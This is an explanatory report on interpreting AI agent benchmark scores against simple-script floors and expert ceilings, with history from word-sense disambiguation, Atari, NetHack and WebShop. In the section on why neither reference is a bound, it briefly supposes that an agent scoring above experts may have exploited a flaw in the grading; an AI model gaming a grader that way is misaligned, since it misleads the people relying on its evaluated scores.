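# Simple Scripts and Expert Solutions as Reference Points for Evaluating LLM Agents

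## Why an agent's score needs a floor and a ceiling

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed grading rule, and the result is usually a single score, such as 55%. Readers need two other scores on the same tasks to interpret it. The floor is the score of a simple procedure, and the ceiling is the score of an expert or of a solution that an expert wrote.

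The meaning of a 55% score depends on the benchmark. In *MetroLLM-Bench*, Hendriks (2026) tested language models as the decision-making part of a metro ticket machine. He also tested a program with no language model, which calls the route planner and the fare calculator in a fixed order and then submits the result. This program earned 77.1% of the available points, so an agent at 55% would be 22 points behind it. One model, Mistral Nemo 12B, scored 56.67%. On *LiveAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of 104 real-world challenges, people solved 69.25% of the tasks and agents solved 23.85%. A score of 55% there would be more than double the agents' result, though still 14 points below people's.

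Hendriks gives no human score. The best model reached 92.03%, but without a ceiling readers can't tell whether a careful station clerk would get 93% or 99%. Missing reference scores are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives benchmark authors a checklist that asks for the results of non-AI baselines and trivial agents, and applies it to ten well-known benchmarks. Six had a non-AI comparison, usually human performance. Only GAIA had anything that counted as a trivial agent, and that was a search engine.

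### What the score belongs to

A task is one scored item of a benchmark. The agent that attempts it consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, prompts and limits. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffolds as strongly affecting both accuracy and cost, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the scaffold and model together.

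A script is also a program, but unlike a scaffold, in which a model makes the choices, it follows a fixed procedure that the programmer wrote in advance. It uses no language model and makes the same choices whenever it gets the same input.

The score also depends on the grader. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the computations of published papers. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% once the faults were fixed and the model ran in a less restrictive scaffold. No one could have told from the 42% alone that the grader was faulty. But an expert who rounded the same way would have failed the same tasks, and a low expert score would have been hard to overlook. This is one reason to use the same grader for the floor, the ceiling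 and the agent.

### Kinds of floor

Some floors require more knowledge of the task than others. The one that requires the least is the do-nothing submission, an empty or unchanged answer that is graded like any other. It tests the benchmark more than the agent, because it shows whether the grader gives marks for no work. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) ran a do-nothing agent on all 300 tasks of ERP-Bench, their benchmark of purchasing and manufacturing work in business software, and it scored zero on every one. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that an empty response passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because those tasks ask for something the airline's rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

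A random baseline picks among the available answers or actions without regard to the task. Comparing an agent's score with it shows whether the agent does better than luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the baseline scores about 25%. Research on game-playing programs commonly sets the zero point of its scale at a random player's score. For agents with open-ended tools, a random baseline is usually a weak reference, because random tool calls seldom complete a booking or repair a program.

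A generic template goes a little further by giving every task the same form of answer, with at most a few blanks filled in from the input. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses something similar when it sets the zero of its scale at what "a random guess or a default recipe" would reach. In a task that asks for a well-trained model, for instance, a default recipe could be the standard training settings, unchanged. An agent that only matches the template has not shown that it gains anything from the particulars of the task.

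The most demanding floor is a fixed pipeline, a script that attempts the whole job from input to final answer. Hendriks's ticket-machine program is one. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) provides another among the non-LLM baselines in BioDesignBench, a 76-task benchmark that also has human baselines. Writing such a pipeline takes real knowledge of the field, and comparing an agent with it shows a buyer whether the language model does better than ordinary software that someone could write once and run for almost nothing.

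The floors are ordered by the effort they take to build, but more effort doesn't always produce a higher score. On the airline tasks, an agent that made random bookings would probably score lower than one that did nothing, because any change to the database would fail the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes. It makes sense to run more than one floor and compare the agent with the highest-scoring one.

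### Kinds of ceiling

The easiest ceiling to obtain is a reference solution, which the benchmark's developers supply with the task. It shows that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a right answer. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) restricts its reference solutions to the tools an agent can call, and they get full marks in 10 to 18 calls. *SkillsBench* (2026) rejects any task whose reference solution fails a single check, and its reviewers then ask whether the solution matches how experts in the field would approach the task. A reference solution does not show how hard the task is, because its writer could take as long as they liked and correct it until it passed. Its score is therefore 100% by construction. An agent that scores 55% against that ceiling has failed 45% of the tasks, all of them solvable, but a competent person might have failed some of them too.

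To compare an agent with a qualified person on a working day, the ceiling should come from an expert working under a time limit. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark on the use of protein-design software, 11 researchers did three of the tasks under the same scoring criteria as the models. They had one hour to write a plan, four to generate protein variants and two to choose among predicted structures, and the rules forbade AI assistants.

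A comparison with experts holds only for the people and conditions tested, and these vary between benchmarks. The ABLE researchers had a doctorate or at least five years of equivalent experience in relevant fields. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, defined experts as biology PhDs with at least two years of programming experience, but acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition. It also notes that its human scores are probably too low, because its tasks required code, and a biologist would normally do some of them with a dedicated DNA-design tool or by hand.

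The best known human result, taken from a competition, a record table or the published literature, is a harder standard. A typical practitioner may be far below it, so an agent can fall short of the record and still be better than almost everyone who does the work.

The highest reference point is the oracle, a hypothetical performer with information or choices that no contestant has. One can build an oracle by having several experts attempt each task and keeping the highest-scoring answer, a selection no single expert could have made beforehand. The oracle's score shows how much room for improvement remains above the human experts. Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench* leaderboard has separate rows for a human expert, at 61.2, and a human oracle, at 74.8. The best agent listed, DeepSeek V3, scores 60.4, which is 0.8 points below the expert and 14.4 below the oracle, so how good it looks depends on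 which row is used as the ceiling.

The word "oracle" has a second meaning that can mislead readers. In the documentation of Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, the "Oracle agent" is a program that runs the task author's solution script. SkillsBench and *Anchor* also use "oracle" for what this report calls a reference solution. A perfect oracle score in this sense means that the task works.

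### Why neither reference is a bound

The script's score and the expert's score are both, strictly speaking, lower bounds on the best possible score, because each has been attained. Papers often call the first a lower bound and the second an upper bound, but an agent may score below the script or above the expert. In mathematics, an upper bound is a number that no admissible value exceeds, so the expert's score is not one.

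An agent can score lower than a script even when it has the same tools and could carry out the same steps. It may misread a result, use up its budget before it submits anything, or take an action where none was wanted. An agent based on GPT-4o resolved 35% of the τ-bench airline tasks, three percentage points less than the empty response.

Agents can also score above the ceiling. Wang and colleagues report that their system beat the best published results by 7% in designing AAV capsids, the protein shells of a virus used to carry gene therapies. If those published results had set the ceiling, the system would have scored above it. Such a score may mean that the agent is better than the experts, that the experts had too little time or unfamiliar tools, as *ABC-Bench* suggests may be true of its own, or that the agent exploited a flaw in the grading.

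True bounds exist where the task is a closed mathematical problem. In ERP-Bench, a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best plan allowed by the rules, proves for each task that no valid plan scores better than the one it has found. Rana and Ivanov therefore treat any agent that seems to satisfy every rule and still beat the optimum as evidence of an error in their formal description of the task or in the grader, whereas an agent could beat a human expert without any such error.

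### The normalised score

Raw scores from different tasks are hard to set side by side. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that a return of 50 can be excellent on one task and poor on another. The usual remedy is to place the agent on a scale that runs from the floor to the ceiling:

normalised score = (agent − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

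Scores can be rescaled so that the floor, set by a simple script, is 0 and the ceiling, set by an expert, is 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the script scores 30 on a benchmark and the expert scores 80. The 50-point gap between them then equals 1 on the new scale.

| Agent's raw score | Calculation | Normalised score | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | (55 − 30) / 50 | 0.5 | The agent closes half the gap between script and expert |
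| 20 | (20 − 30) / 50 | −0.2 | The agent is below the script by a fifth of the gap |
| 90 | (90 − 30) / 50 | 1.2 | The agent is above the expert by a fifth of the gap |

A value of 0.5 does not mean that the agent solves half the tasks or is half as good as an expert in any other sense. Only a task-by-task comparison can show whether the agent solves the tasks the script solves and some more, or a largely different set.

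The formula rescales scores linearly, so it doesn't change the order of the agents on a single benchmark. Everything it adds comes from the two references, and changing either one changes the agent's value. With the expert at 80, the agent at 55 gets 50/75, or 0.67, when the floor is a do-nothing submission that scores 5, but only 5/30, or 0.17, when the floor is a strong pipeline that scores 50. An expert score that is too low also inflates the agent's value. If awkward tools had held the expert to 60 instead of 80, with the script back at 30, the agent at 55 would have received 0.83 instead of 0.5.

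The choice of human matters just as much. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which applies this score to Atari games, allows either the average human or the best human as the ceiling. A score of 1 means ordinary human-level play if the ceiling is the average human, and a score above 1 means superhuman play only if the ceiling is the best human. If the expert at 80 is typical and the best one alive scores 100, the agent at 90 drops from 1.2 to 0.86 when the best expert becomes the ceiling.

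A score of 0 can mean different things on different benchmarks. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a data-analysis benchmark, sets 0 at a human's submission and 1 at the theoretical optimum. A score of 0.5 there means the agent closed half the gap between the human result and the optimum, which is a far stronger result than closing half the gap between a script and an expert. A score of −1 means the agent fell short of the human by as much as the human fell short of the optimum.

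Normalisation works poorly when the two references are close together. If a script scores 30 and an expert scores 32, one raw point changes the normalised score by 0.5, and a few tasks like that can dominate the average across tasks. If the script beats the expert, the denominator is negative, so an agent that beats the script gets a negative score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) divides by the absolute gap, so agents that beat the floor get positive scores. But when the floor is higher than the human score, the human reference becomes −1, so 1 no longer marks human performance.

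Some papers also clip scores outside the interval. The robotics paper describes its ceiling as an "expert or single-task upper bound", sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and multiplies by 1,000. Under that rule, the agents at 20 and 90 would score 0 and 1,000, the same as the script and the expert.

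## 1992 to 2021: reference scores before language agents

### Word senses: a simple rule and a panel of judges

By 1992, computational linguists were comparing programs against both a lower and an upper bound on performance. The programs did word-sense disambiguation, which means working out which meaning a word has in a particular passage, such as whether "crane" refers to a bird or a machine. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) discuss two such programs they had built at AT&T Bell Laboratories. After using the programs for a few months, they were convinced that both were very good, but they wanted firmer evidence than their own impression.

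Scores in the literature were hard to interpret because researchers disagreed about how difficult the test words were. Uri Zernik had reported 70% on the word "interest" and warned that scores might be lower on other words, whereas Gale and colleagues thought "interest" was harder than most. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given up on machine translation in 1960, when programs could determine the meaning of only about 75% of the words in a sentence. A score of 70% therefore meant that the field had made no progress in thirty years if "interest" was an easy word, but it could be a sign of progress if the word was hard.

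For the floor, they used a rule that ignores the context and always gives a word its commonest sense. They compared it with Yarowsky's program on twelve words from earlier papers, four of which appear here with the average for all twelve:

| Word | Always the commonest sense | Yarowsky's program |
|---|---|---|
| issue | 96% | 94% |
| duty | 87% | 96% |
| interest | 60% | 72% |
| bow | 48% | 91% |
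| Average of 12 words | 70% | 92% |

The program scored 91% on "bow", 43 points more than always choosing the word's most common sense, whatever the sentence. It scored higher on "issue", at 94%, but this was the only one of the twelve words on which it did worse than that rule. The program took no account of how common each sense was, which put it at a disadvantage on a word that nearly always has the same meaning.

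Because papers on ambiguity tend to discuss difficult words, the researchers also drew a random sample of 97 words. Of these, 67 had only one sense, so the rule could not get them wrong, and it averaged 92% on the full sample. A program that scored 90% on the same words would have done worse than the rule. On the other 30 words, the rule averaged 75%, which the researchers gave as their lower bound.

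The researchers counted the senses in the test material itself, so the rule's score was the highest that any rule could get by giving every occurrence of a word the same sense. In *Using a Semantic Concordance for Sense Identification*, Miller, Chodorow and colleagues estimated the most common senses from separate text. They used 103 passages in which human readers had marked the sense of every noun, verb, adjective and adverb, and tested the rule on each passage after counting senses in the others. It was right on 69% of all these words and 58% of the ambiguous ones, while random guessing would have scored 45% and 27% respectively. The drop from 75% to 58% doesn't measure only the effect of counting senses in separate text, because the texts, the dictionary and the averaging method were different too. Miller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate rule, based on which senses tend to occur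 in the same sentence, and it did no better than the simple one.

Gale and colleagues estimated the ceiling by measuring how often human judges agree with one another. The answer key consists of human judgments, so where the judges disagree there is no reliable way to mark a program right or wrong. The amount of agreement depended heavily on the judges' task. In an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted cards with sentences on them into piles by the meaning of a noun, and they agreed only 68% of the time, seven points below the 75% floor. With a ceiling that low, a researcher could hardly show that any program was better than the rule of always choosing the most common sense.

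The researchers wanted both references because the distance between them, which they called the "dynamic range", determines whether a test can separate better programs from worse ones. Their example was labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, where a similar simple rule scored about 90% and judges agreed about 95% of the time. Most programs already scored close to 95%, which left little room to measure improvement.

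To widen the range for word senses, they made the judges' task easier. Five people, three of them the paper's authors, looked at 82 pairs of text extracts and decided for each pair whether a word had the same sense in both. On average they matched the majority opinion 96.8% of the time. Two judges exceeded this "upper bound" by matching the majority on all 82 pairs.

The 75% floor came from picking a sense, but the 96.8% ceiling came from a different task, judging whether two extracts used a word in the same sense. On that second task, a rule that always answered "same" would have been right at least 63% of the time, judging from the pairs that the majority put in the same sense. Gale and colleagues acknowledged that redefining the problem was a major step, but said they knew no other way to get enough range. Their results show that people could agree well above the level of a simple rule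 on some version of the problem, but the two figures can't serve as the ends of a single scale for judging Yarowsky's 92%.

### Rules that look at one attribute

A year later, the machine-learning researcher Robert Holte ran a similar check on programs that learn to classify examples. A dataset of this kind is a table. In one of them, each row is a member of the US Congress, the columns, called attributes, hold the member's positions on various bills, and the program has to work out the member's party. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, compared two programs on 16 such datasets. C4, one of the best learning programs of the time, builds a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about different attributes. Holte's own program, 1R, uses only one attribute:

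1. For each value of an attribute, it finds the commonest class among the training examples with that value.
2. It turns these pairs into a rule, such as "if the member voted yes on this bill, predict Democrat; if no, predict Republican".
3. It does the same for every attribute and keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples.

Holte trained both programs on a random two thirds of each dataset, tested them on the remaining third, and averaged 25 repetitions. 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4 on average. Holte called this average misleading, because on 12 of the 16 datasets the difference was smaller. Two datasets, one on chess positions and one on soybean diseases, accounted for much of it, and without them 1R was only 3.1 points behind. Five of the datasets show the range of results:

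| Dataset | Always the commonest class | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Chess positions | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

At the time, the usual floor was the share of examples in the most common class. C4 beat that floor by 34.2 points on the congressional votes, but a rule about a single bill beat it by 33.8. On the chess positions, C4 did need its more complex tree. 1R alone is not a reliable floor, since on the breast cancer data it scored lower than a rule that gives every patient the same answer.

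To check whether 1R was merely choosing the wrong attribute, Holte computed the score it would have had if it had always picked the candidate rule that did best on the test examples. No method of choosing among those rules could score higher, but this score was still 2.1 points below C4's on average. Without the chess dataset, the gap was only 0.28 points.

Holte found that at least nine of the 16 datasets were probably typical of problems that arise in practice, which weakens the objection that they were too easy, though he accepted that none was as hard as predicting the structure of a protein. 1R did worst on chess and soybeans, the two datasets that researchers had most likely tailored for learning programs. A chess expert had designed the chess attributes specifically for a program that builds decision trees.

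He proposed that researchers use the accuracy of a one-attribute rule, fitted to the whole dataset, as a benchmark for new programs, instead of the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. This benchmark takes little more computation and is often much harder to beat. He thought a complex rule was justified only if it was correspondingly more accurate than a simple one. As an example, he cited a published decision tree for the congressional votes that had 12 end points and an accuracy of 88.2%, while 1R's rule had three end points and an accuracy of 95.2%.

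### Atari games and the average human

Researchers working on game-playing programs made the normalised score a standard way to report results. These programs learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the game's points as the reward, and researchers commonly test them on more than fifty Atari 2600 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the convention of scaling each game's scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Many papers report this scale as percentages, with the human at 100.

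Researchers then average the normalised scores over all the games, and here a single game can do a lot of damage. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Game | Random player | Human | Program | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,100 | 300 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| C | 500 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 0.7 |
| D | 20 | 30 | 520 | 50 |
| Mean | | | | 12.85 |

The program does worse than the human on three of the four games, yet by its mean score of 12.85 it would be almost thirteen times as far above random play as the human is. In game D the human beat the random player by only ten points, so ten points there add as much to the program's mean as a thousand points in game A. If the program improved to exactly human level on games A, B and C, its mean would rise only to 13.25. If the human had scored 40 instead of 30 on game D, the same program's mean would fall to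 6.6.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two well-known programs, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had human-normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond, which pulled their means far above their medians. A few games also dominated the mean on Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests whether programs cope with unfamiliar levels, where researchers often normalised by the score of an older learning program, PPO. For Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues recommend normalising by estimates of the lowest and highest possible scores instead.

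Another objection is that the usual human scores for Atari came from a games tester rather than a champion, so someone who had practised a game for years might easily beat a program that reaches 1. Later researchers have therefore also used human world records as the ceiling, which can change the results greatly. If the record on game D were 1,020, the program's score of 50 would become 0.5. Using records doesn't help, though, with a game on which even the record is close to random play.

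### Better ways to average

The median is the usual way to limit the effect of outliers. In the invented table it is 0.6, which describes the program much better than 12.85 does. But the median doesn't reflect most of the results. If a program scores 0.6 on each of eight games and a change to its code then reduces three of those scores to 0, the median is still 0.6.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. To compute it, a researcher sorts the scores from all games and training runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and takes the mean of the rest. In the example with eight games, the four middle scores are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so the interquartile mean falls to 0.45. A single score of 50 would have no such effect, since it would be in the discarded top quarter.

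Another of their measures, the optimality gap, shows how far a program falls short of a target, normally the human score of 1. Each score below 1 counts by its shortfall, and each score of 1 or more counts as zero:

optimality gap = average of max(0, 1 − normalised score)

For games A to D the shortfalls are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so the gap is 0.4. A lower gap is better, and a very high score on one game cannot make up for poor play on another. The measure suits a researcher who wants human-level play on every game and doesn't care how far the program exceeds it. It cannot distinguish between two programs that both score above the human on every game. On the full set of Atari games, the two measures ranked programs differently. Newer programs had generally improved on the interquartile mean, but they seemed to have got worse on the games where programs were still below human level.

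Any single number hides this sort of pattern, so the paper also recommends a performance profile. This is a curve that shows, for every possible score τ, the share of runs that did better:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (number of runs)

For the invented program, the curve is at 75% at a score of 0.4, 50% at 0.6, and 25% at 1. A single score of 50 raises the curve at high scores, but by no more than one run's share at any point. A program whose curve is higher everywhere is better by any reasonable average, but more often the curves cross. For instance, the curve for a program called IQN was above the curve for another, Rainbow, at scores of 2 and more and below it at lower scores. The choice between them depends on whether one wants very high scores on some games or fewer weak scores.

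Chance also affects all these measures. Learning programs start from random settings and make random choices, so two training runs of the same program end with different scores. Most papers on Atari 100k, a version of the benchmark with 26 games and only two to three hours of play on each, reported three or five runs. To measure this effect, Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five published programs 100 times and drew smaller sets of runs from the results. They found that a reliable median needs roughly 50 to 100 runs, more than most laboratories can manage. Their analysis suggested that one program, DER, might be better than another, OTR, although OTR had the higher published median.

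The proposed remedy is to report an interval along with the score. For each game, the researcher randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, allowing repeats, and then computes the average over all games. After repeating this many times, the researcher reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Ten runs per game were enough for good intervals, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. The interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals than the median, so it could detect the same improvement with far fewer runs.

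Statistics cannot make scores comparable if researchers measured them in different ways. Some papers reported a program's best score at any point in training, while others reported its score at the end. A program called CURL had appeared to be better than DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the more generous method used for CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published result. A floor or ceiling copied from an older paper is likewise comparable only if it was measured in the same way.

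### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

On Atari, the low reference score came from a player that pressed buttons at random. In a 2021 competition, learned programs competed against scripts that people had written to win NetHack, a game in which a character descends through about fifty levels of a dungeon, retrieves an amulet and returns to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon every time, a player whose character dies has to start again from the beginning, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

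*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that accepted both hand-written programs and programs that used a neural network, with separate prizes for each. The organisers ranked entries by number of games won, then by median score, then by mean score. In the final phase they ran up to three submissions per finalist, each on 4,096 games, and varied the character so that a program couldn't specialise in an easy one. The competition drew 631 submissions.

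Scripts took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural category. RAPH was itself largely a script, with a neural network for fighting and hand-written code for eating, exploring and choosing what to do next. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that AutoAscend's median score was more than four times that of purely neural entries.

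AutoAscend was still not a strong player. Hambro and colleagues describe its score of 5,300 as only just above a beginner's, and *The NetHack Challenge* (2021), the organisers' account, reports that no program won any of more than half a million games. Human players who win score 6.98 million on average. If that average were the top of the normalised scale, AutoAscend's nearly threefold lead over RAPH would be a difference of only about 0.0005.

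The points also measured progress towards winning imperfectly. Many entrants had their programs stay in the upper levels and kill weak monsters for points, which protected fragile characters but could never win the game. An earlier script, BotHack, had won NetHack, but *LuckyMera* (2023), a paper on a framework for building NetHack programs, notes that BotHack won mostly through an exploit that later versions removed.

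The scripts' advantage came largely from the memory, priorities and rules that programmers could build into them. AutoAscend records the levels it has visited, the monsters it has seen and the contents of the character's bag. Each of its strategies is a routine for one purpose, and a more urgent strategy can interrupt a less urgent one. Combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat when the character is close to death. Explicit rules also cover food. The character eats fresh corpses that are safe, otherwise eats stored rations when hungry, and prays only when it is fainting and at least 500 turns have passed since the last prayer.

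A neural network that learned from the score had to discover all this by choosing among 113 keystrokes at each step, and rewards often came long after the decisions that earned them. It had no easy way to use the players' guides that script writers could turn into code. The organisers found that both winning script teams had planned to enter the neural category but switched when their hand-written methods scaled much better. A lack of machine-learning skill among the script writers therefore doesn't explain the result.

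AutoAscend is a much harder baseline to beat than the most-frequent-sense rule or 1R. The organisers supplied starter programs for the neural category but none for scripts, and the script teams wrote theirs from scratch, often in many thousands of lines. A learned program that loses to such a script may still have learned a good deal. RAPH and the other neural entries had improved almost fivefold on the median score of the organisers' own learned program from 2020. A comparison with that earlier program alone would have shown rapid progress, but not that hand-written code was still far ahead.

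Piterbarg and colleagues tested some of the explanations for the gap. They recorded more than 100,000 of AutoAscend's games, and the strategy it was following at each step, then trained neural networks to imitate its play. A network that also learned to predict the strategy scored 40% higher than one that learned only the keystrokes. For a larger type of network, however, the strategy labels lowered the score. Neither more data nor a bigger model seemed likely to close the gap. Their best network, which combined imitation with trial and error, reached a median score of 972, compared with 4,918 for AutoAscend in the same tests.

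Language models benefit from ready-made routines too. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models either NetHack's basic commands or a library of 78 hand-written routines for tasks such as exploring and fighting. The routines raised the average score from 84 to 318 and cut the cost of a game by 86%. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached the fourth level of the dungeon in 84% of its games with the routines and in 3% without them.

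## 2022 to 2024: language agents compared with fixed rules and simple baselines

### The WebShop task

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark for language agents, had both a simple baseline and an expert reference from the start. It simulates an online shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent receives a written request and has to buy a product that satisfies it, such as black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 requests, and the researchers set 500 aside for testing.

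The agent types a query on the search page and clicks buttons on every other page, for instance to open a product, select a colour, go back or buy. The search engine matches words and returns up to 50 products, ten to a page. The task ends when the agent buys a product.

The worker who wrote a request was looking at one target product, with its attributes (such as "waterproof") and its options (such as colour and size). A program grades the purchase against what the worker asked for:

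reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The sneaker request contains two attributes, one option and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys the right sneakers at the right price but does not select the colour gets 3/4. The type match is 1 for the right type of product and as low as 0 for the wrong type, so an agent cannot earn full marks for buying butter when the request was for plant-based meat.

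Yao and colleagues report each shopper's score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100, and success rate, which is the share of requests with a reward of exactly 1. A product other than the target can receive a reward of 1 if it meets every requirement.

### A rule, a trained model and human experts

The rule that served as the floor has three steps:

1. Paste the whole request into the search box.
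2. Open the first product in the results.
3. Buy it without selecting any options.

The fixed rule, which buys the first search result without selecting any options, succeeded on 9.6% of the test requests but scored 45.6. The first result often has some of the right attributes and an acceptable price, which earns partial credit. But the rule can't get full marks when the request names a colour or a size, because it never selects one.

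For the best trained agent, the researchers recorded 1,012 shopping sessions by people and trained two small language models to imitate them. One model wrote the search queries and the other chose which button to click. They trained a second version further by trial and error, using the reward as feedback.

| Shopper | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 9.6% | 45.6 |
| Imitation | 29.1% | 59.9 |
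| Imitation, then trial and error | 28.7% | 62.4 |
| Human experts | 59.6% | 82.1 |

On the success rate, the imitation agent's normalised score is (29.1 − 9.6) / (59.6 − 9.6) = 0.39. It succeeded about half as often as the experts but closed only about two fifths of the gap between the rule and the experts. The extra trial-and-error training raised the average score and slightly lowered the success rate. The agent trained this way looked at fewer products and matched fewer options, so it made more purchases that were nearly right.

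One agent, which learned only by trial and error without first imitating people, did worse than even this weak rule-based baseline.

Yao and colleagues also examined why the rule scored poorly. They built an oracle that had access to the hidden grading information and, for a given query, tried every product and every option in the results before buying the best. With the rule's own query, the pasted request, the oracle succeeded 52.6% of the time. Buying the first product unexamined therefore hurt the rule much more than its search did. The trained agent also gained little from writing its own queries, since its success rate fell by only about 3 points when it had to paste in the request instead.

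They then ran the rule and the trained agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, using 100 of the test requests, and graded the purchases by hand. The last column is the imitation agent's normalised score on each site.

| Site | Rule | Imitation | People | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 9.6% | 29.1% | 59.6% | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 19% | 27% | 65% | 0.17 |
| eBay | 7% | 21% | 40% | 0.42 |

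The agent did about as well on Amazon as in the simulation, but the rule did twice as well as it had in the simulation, probably because Amazon has a better search engine. The agent's lead therefore shrank from 19.5 points to 8. These figures are rough, with only 100 requests per site, but they show how much an agent's apparent skill can depend on the quality of a tool that the rule also uses.

### Who counted as an expert

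WebShop chose its "experts" from crowd workers, not professional buyers. The workers were given five practice requests, and 13 qualified with an average reward above 0.75. The seven with the best results became the experts. Eight of the 13, including five experts, took part in the human evaluation and together succeeded on 50.0% of requests. Individual success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%.

The imitation agent's normalised score depends on which of these people define the top of the scale. It is 0.33 with the best individual, 0.39 with the experts and 0.48 with all eight participants. With the worst individual it would be about 49, because that worker beat the rule by only 0.4 points.

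The worst worker's average score, 45.8, was almost the same as the rule's. The written guide for workers had warned them against pasting in the whole request and always clicking the first item, which is what the rule does. Yao and colleagues attribute many of the human failures to impatience. Workers earned 70 cents per purchase however well they did, so people with a stronger reason to be careful might have scored higher.

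The grader also lowered the experts' scores because it required exact wording. A product that the seller described as "easy carry", for example, did not count as "lightweight". When the researchers marked 100 expert purchases by hand and accepted synonyms, the average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9. The same check added only 1.4 points for the average workers. Some of the experts' failures were therefore good purchases that the grader had scored too low.

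### ReAct and the scores since

A few months after WebShop appeared, a language model with no training on the shop beat the trained agents. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B with one worked example. They tested a version called Act, in which the model produced only actions, and one called ReAct, in which it also wrote short pieces of reasoning, for instance about whether a product's options fitted the request. Act succeeded on 30.1% of the 500 test requests and ReAct on 40.0%, which is 0.41 and 0.61 of the way from the rule's success rate to the experts'. The paper's results table includes the experts but not the rule.

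Later agents performed about as well as people. In *LASER* (2023), an agent based on GPT-4 succeeded 62.0% of the time on the real Amazon site, compared with 65% for people. *Reflect before Act* (2025) reports a success rate of about 61% in its own tests, compared with 29% for ReAct. That is slightly above the 59.6% that WebShop's experts achieved.

Small models trained on the task now score far higher. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose score rose from 37% to over 85%, while its actions per purchase fell from more than seven to about four, compared with three for the 2022 rule. In October 2026, *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* reported 79.4% for another 7-billion-parameter model. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.2% for a model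 of the same size.

A success rate of 79.4% would be 1.4 on the 2022 scale, but the shop has often changed. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version with 1,000 products and program-generated requests. *TSBPO* (2026), whose agent succeeded in 81.07% of 3,000 attempts, also uses 1,000 products. If a search still returns 50 products, it covers a twentieth of such a shop, which makes the right product much easier to find. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) stayed closer to the original conditions and kept the human-written requests and 100,000 products. Its 7-billion-parameter agent without special training succeeded on 28 of 100 requests.

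The rule would probably do better in a small shop too, but the main results tables of *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* and of Zhang and colleagues include no scores for a rule or for people. Without new reference scores, we can't tell how much of the rise from 29% to about 80% came from better agents rather than an easier shop.

The missing floor matters for current general-purpose models as well. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* also tested three of them without training them on the task:

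| Shopper | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.2% | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.0% | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.0% | 27.9 |
| Rule, in the 2022 shop | 9.6% | 45.6 |

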